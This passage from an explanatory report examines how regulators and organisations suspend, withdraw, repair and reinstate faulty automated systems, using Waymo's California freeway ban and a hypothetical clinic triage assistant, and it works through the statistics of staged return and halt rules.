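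The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the same day. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. City-street service continues, with more than half a million rides a week. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no date for a decision when the ban became public on 17 November.

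### Waymo's safety record and the ban

Waymo says that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. If that is right, human drivers would have five to six times as many injury crashes over the same distance, and 20 times as many causing serious injury.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the figures give an incomplete picture because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software. For example, the 270 million miles ended in June, but passengers did not return to the freeways until late July, so none of those miles could show how the repaired cars would handle freeway construction with passengers on board.

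Reimer also thinks that driverless cars must be "magnitudes safer" than people if companies want to expand. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Waymo, by its own figures, meets that standard for serious crashes but not for all injury crashes. Reimer may be right about what the public will accept. But if regulators made this standard a rule, it would keep more human drivers on the road even where they injured five times as many people as driverless cars did.

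The DMV said it imposed the ban because of repeated incidents in construction zones on Route 101, not a single harm. Waymo said these incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The video of the police incident circulated just before the order and may have affected its timing.

The incursions were rare. Waymo's cars pass through construction zones of all kinds more than 10,000 times a day, so the 13 incidents between 11 April and 18 May amount to fewer than one in every 29,000 encounters. But 15 of the 16 incursions reported in April, May and November happened on three days. Although the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", this pattern is more typical of a systematic fault, because when the software mishandles a closure, it can do so in every car that arrives there.

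The DMV was right to act before anyone was hurt. It already knew the cars could drive into places where people were working on foot and that the first repair had not solved the problem. An injury would have added little to this evidence. Construction workers also can't avoid the risk by choosing another taxi, and they gain nothing from a passenger's faster journey.

The restriction was narrow enough to preserve most of the benefit. Passengers can still use Waymo, although Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, points out that avoiding highways can make trips longer, so some people may switch to a human driver and face a higher risk of a crash. Longer routes through the city also bring the cars near more pedestrians. The DMV should consider these drawbacks if the ban lasts, but suspending the whole service would have had far greater ones.

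### Legal powers in December 2026

Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can limit a driverless vehicle company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local emergency officials can also order companies to clear an area, and the companies must direct their vehicles out within two minutes. Police can now cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law (Zhou, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, 2026).

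The DMV can still take the stronger step of revoking the permit a company needs to offer a driverless service if the agency finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". This lets officials act on an unfamiliar danger, but it also makes their decisions harder for companies to predict. In 2023 Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. The Waymo order shows that the DMV can now respond to a dangerous fault without stopping the whole service.

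Under federal law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and repair it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. The Waymo recall required a software repair but did not ban the cars from freeways. Waymo had taken them off freeways three weeks before it decided on the recall, and brought them back about six weeks after it began updating the software.

In the European Union, the developer's duty to act under Article 20 of the AI Act won't apply to emergency triage systems until 2 December 2027, or to high-risk AI in products covered by other safety laws until 2 August 2028. Regulators have had powers over risky systems under Article 79 since 2 August 2026, but most of the requirements they would enforce against the triage assistant don't apply yet. If the assistant is a medical device, national authorities can already restrict, withdraw or recall it under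 the EU's medical device regulation.

### Why organisations have abandoned algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to abandon, including chatbots, hiring tools, facial recognition and systems that allocate welfare benefits. By the time of the study, organisations had dropped 24 of them in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often such campaigns succeed.

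They divide the typical campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover the algorithm or its harm, investigate it, publicise what they find and argue with its owner. The owner or an authority then decides what to do, and if the algorithm is withdrawn, people have to deal with what it leaves behind.

Most of the owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and publicity often prompted the decision. Oregon's human services department had spent four years testing a tool to predict child maltreatment when it decided to stop, two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Campaigns that relied on courts took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care was cut by an algorithm spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before settling.

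Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether an algorithm fell and how quickly:

- whether the people it affected were its users or had no say in its use;
- what its owner hoped to gain from it;
- how many other systems and procedures depended on it;
- whether the public knew about it;
- whether outsiders could test it;
- how visible the criticism was;
- what laws and regulators applied.

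The list does not include whether people did better with the algorithm than without it. Organisations may still have considered this, because few of them explained their decisions and the researchers relied on public sources. But the listed factors suggest that the worst systems may not be the first to go. By these factors, a useful chatbot with one notorious error is easier to remove than a harmful benefits system that nobody outside the government can inspect.

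Withdrawing a system can leave a gap in service when the alternative has already gone. The US National Eating Disorders Association fired its hotline staff shortly before activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. The association then removed the chatbot too. That may well have been right, but people who would once have called the hotline now had neither.

Some owners repaired their systems instead. After independent researchers found flaws in a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, its developer, Epic, rebuilt it and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients' data. But improving a system's accuracy is no reason to keep it if it does harm by working as intended. A more accurate facial recognition system, for example, could still help a government track its critics. The triage assistant is different because its harm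 comes from its mistakes.

### How to remove a system

Switching off a system immediately may be too dangerous, even if the system does net harm. Suppose the assistant misses 7 emergencies per 10,000, and the clinics decide to replace it with nurses, who miss 5. Hiring the nurses will take three months, with a third of them arriving at the end of each month. Until then, the only other option is an overstretched telephone line that misses 10.

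| How the clinics make the change | Missed emergencies over the three months |
|---|---|
| Switch the assistant off at once | 83 |
| Keep the assistant until all the nurses arrive | 70 |
| Hand over a third of the patients as each group of nurses arrives | 63 |

The clinics should begin with the patients for whom the assistant is most dangerous. If it failed badly for infants, for example, the few nurses already available should take over the infants' cases on the first day.

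O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a substitute before anything goes wrong and writing it into the contract. The substitute could be an earlier version of the model, simpler software or human staff. They would first warn customers whose users could come to serious harm, then ordinary subscribers. They caution that a contract guaranteeing constant service could push a developer to bring a dangerous model back too early. The clinics' contract should therefore let the developer suspend the assistant for safety reasons without a penalty, and specify who pays for the extra nurses.

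Removing the assistant doesn't undo what it has already told people. About 3,300 patients will have used it in the last three days, and at the usual rate it will have missed one emergency among them. The clinics should contact the patients with the most worrying symptoms, and look further back for others whom a known fault may have affected.

In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, owners did not reconsider the decisions that an abandoned algorithm had already made. Companies did not reread rejected job applications, and Oregon did not reopen child welfare cases. In Britain, however, exam boards replaced algorithm-adjusted grades with teachers' assessments after protests.

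*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes six kinds of "debris" that a withdrawn system leaves behind: continuing distrust of the institution, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost human skills, tainted records, procedures built around the system, and harm that nobody has put right. At the clinics, patients' files might still contain the assistant's "not urgent" labels, which could mislead a doctor a year later. The clinics should mark these labels as coming from a withdrawn system.

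The paper proposes a protocol of 13 steps. An organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system, then preserves its outputs and checks what it was really used for. Later steps include:

- reviewing incidents and near misses;
- checking records, procedures and staff skills for lasting damage;
- letting people challenge past decisions and seek compensation;
- naming an officer responsible for the remaining problems;
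- carrying out repairs and publishing what changed.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why someone must stay responsible for compensating victims after a system is no longer used. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, and officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government promised compensation, but in 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received a payment.

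Frimpong doubts that many organisations will follow the protocol voluntarily, because it requires them to produce evidence that others could use against them. Frimpong suggests making the protocol a condition of contracts or licences and protecting people who report failures in good faith, but does not test whether the protocol reduces harm. Before they close the project, the clinics could still adopt the protocol's most useful parts cheaply by naming the responsible officer and paying for a review of past cases.

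### How to bring a system back

The clinics should set the standard the assistant must meet before they see the repaired version's test results. Otherwise, a developer who wants the assistant back in use can choose tests it passes, and frightened managers can keep adding new ones.

For the infants, the assistant should at least match the nurses, who miss 5 of their 40 emergencies, or 12.5%. By the rule of three, 24 test emergencies without a miss would show this with 95% confidence, and 300 would show that it misses fewer than 1%. The clinics see only 40 such emergencies a year, so clinicians would have to write most of the test cases, and the developer shouldn't see them in advance. The clinics should also rerun a large sample of ordinary consultations, because the repair may have caused new errors elsewhere.

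This problem is harder for Waymo, which would need about 87,000 encounters without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one construction zone in 29,000. The fleet has that many encounters in nine days, but most are probably on city streets, and many cars may pass the same closure. The DMV should therefore count different freeway closures, not just encounters, and include the kinds that the cars mishandled in April, May and November. Specialists behind the wheel can collect this evidence without putting workers at the same risk.

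After the tests, the clinics can start using the assistant again for a share of patients while nurses see the rest. Suppose they wait for the results of its first 10,000 consultations, and hospital records arrive two weeks late. The table shows the effects of returning at different speeds if the repair has worked and the assistant misses 3 per 10,000, or if the repair has gone badly wrong and it misses 20.

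| Share of patients using the assistant | Weeks until the results | Extra misses if the repair worked, compared with a full return | Extra misses if it went wrong, compared with using only nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3 | 0 | 38 |
| Half | 4.6 | 4 | 27 |
| A tenth | 15 | 21 | 17 |

A very cautious return can do more harm than a quick one. Starting with a tenth of patients is better than starting with half only if the chance of a badly failed repair is above about 65%, and a system with that high a chance of failure shouldn't return at all. Starting with half is better than a full return if the chance is above about 23%. After thorough tests the chance should be lower than that, but starting with half is still reasonable if the clinics fear something much worse than 20 misses per 10,000.

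Some systems should return with permanent conditions. The FDA let natalizumab back only for registered patients who are checked regularly. The clinics might likewise keep sending certain infants to a nurse even after the assistant passes its tests.

### When to halt it again

Before the assistant returns, the clinics should also decide when they would halt it again. They could do so if it misses 7 or more emergencies in its first 10,000 consultations. If its true rate is 3 missed emergencies per 10,000, this rule has only a 3% chance of a false alarm. The rule would almost certainly halt the assistant if the true rate were 20, but would do so only 55% of the time if it were 7, so the clinics would still need their long-term monitoring.

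They shouldn't wait for more cases if the original error returns. If the assistant wrongly sends home even one infant in the same circumstances, and a replay confirms the error, that is enough reason to exclude those infants again the same day. If logs are missing or the software has changed without notice, they should stop using the assistant until the developer explains why.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it. The clinics could similarly let any nurse take a patient off the assistant, and any clinic manager exclude a group of patients. Only the person responsible for the whole system should be able to switch it off everywhere, because shutting it down also leads to missed emergencies.

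A repeated failure is also evidence that the repair didn't work. Suppose the clinics were 90% confident that it had. If the repair worked, there was a 2% chance of seeing the same error again within a few months, and if it didn't, there was a 60% chance. Once the error reappears, their confidence should fall to about 23%. They have good reason to demand more than another assurance from the same engineers.

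For a similar reason, Waymo no longer decides alone when to return to California's freeways. The company described its May restrictions as voluntary, but after the incursions in November it needs the DMV's approval to return. If an approved repair also fails, the DMV could bar driverless cars only from freeways with construction work, provided Waymo can reliably identify those freeways. If it can't, freeway driving should remain suspended while the city service continues.
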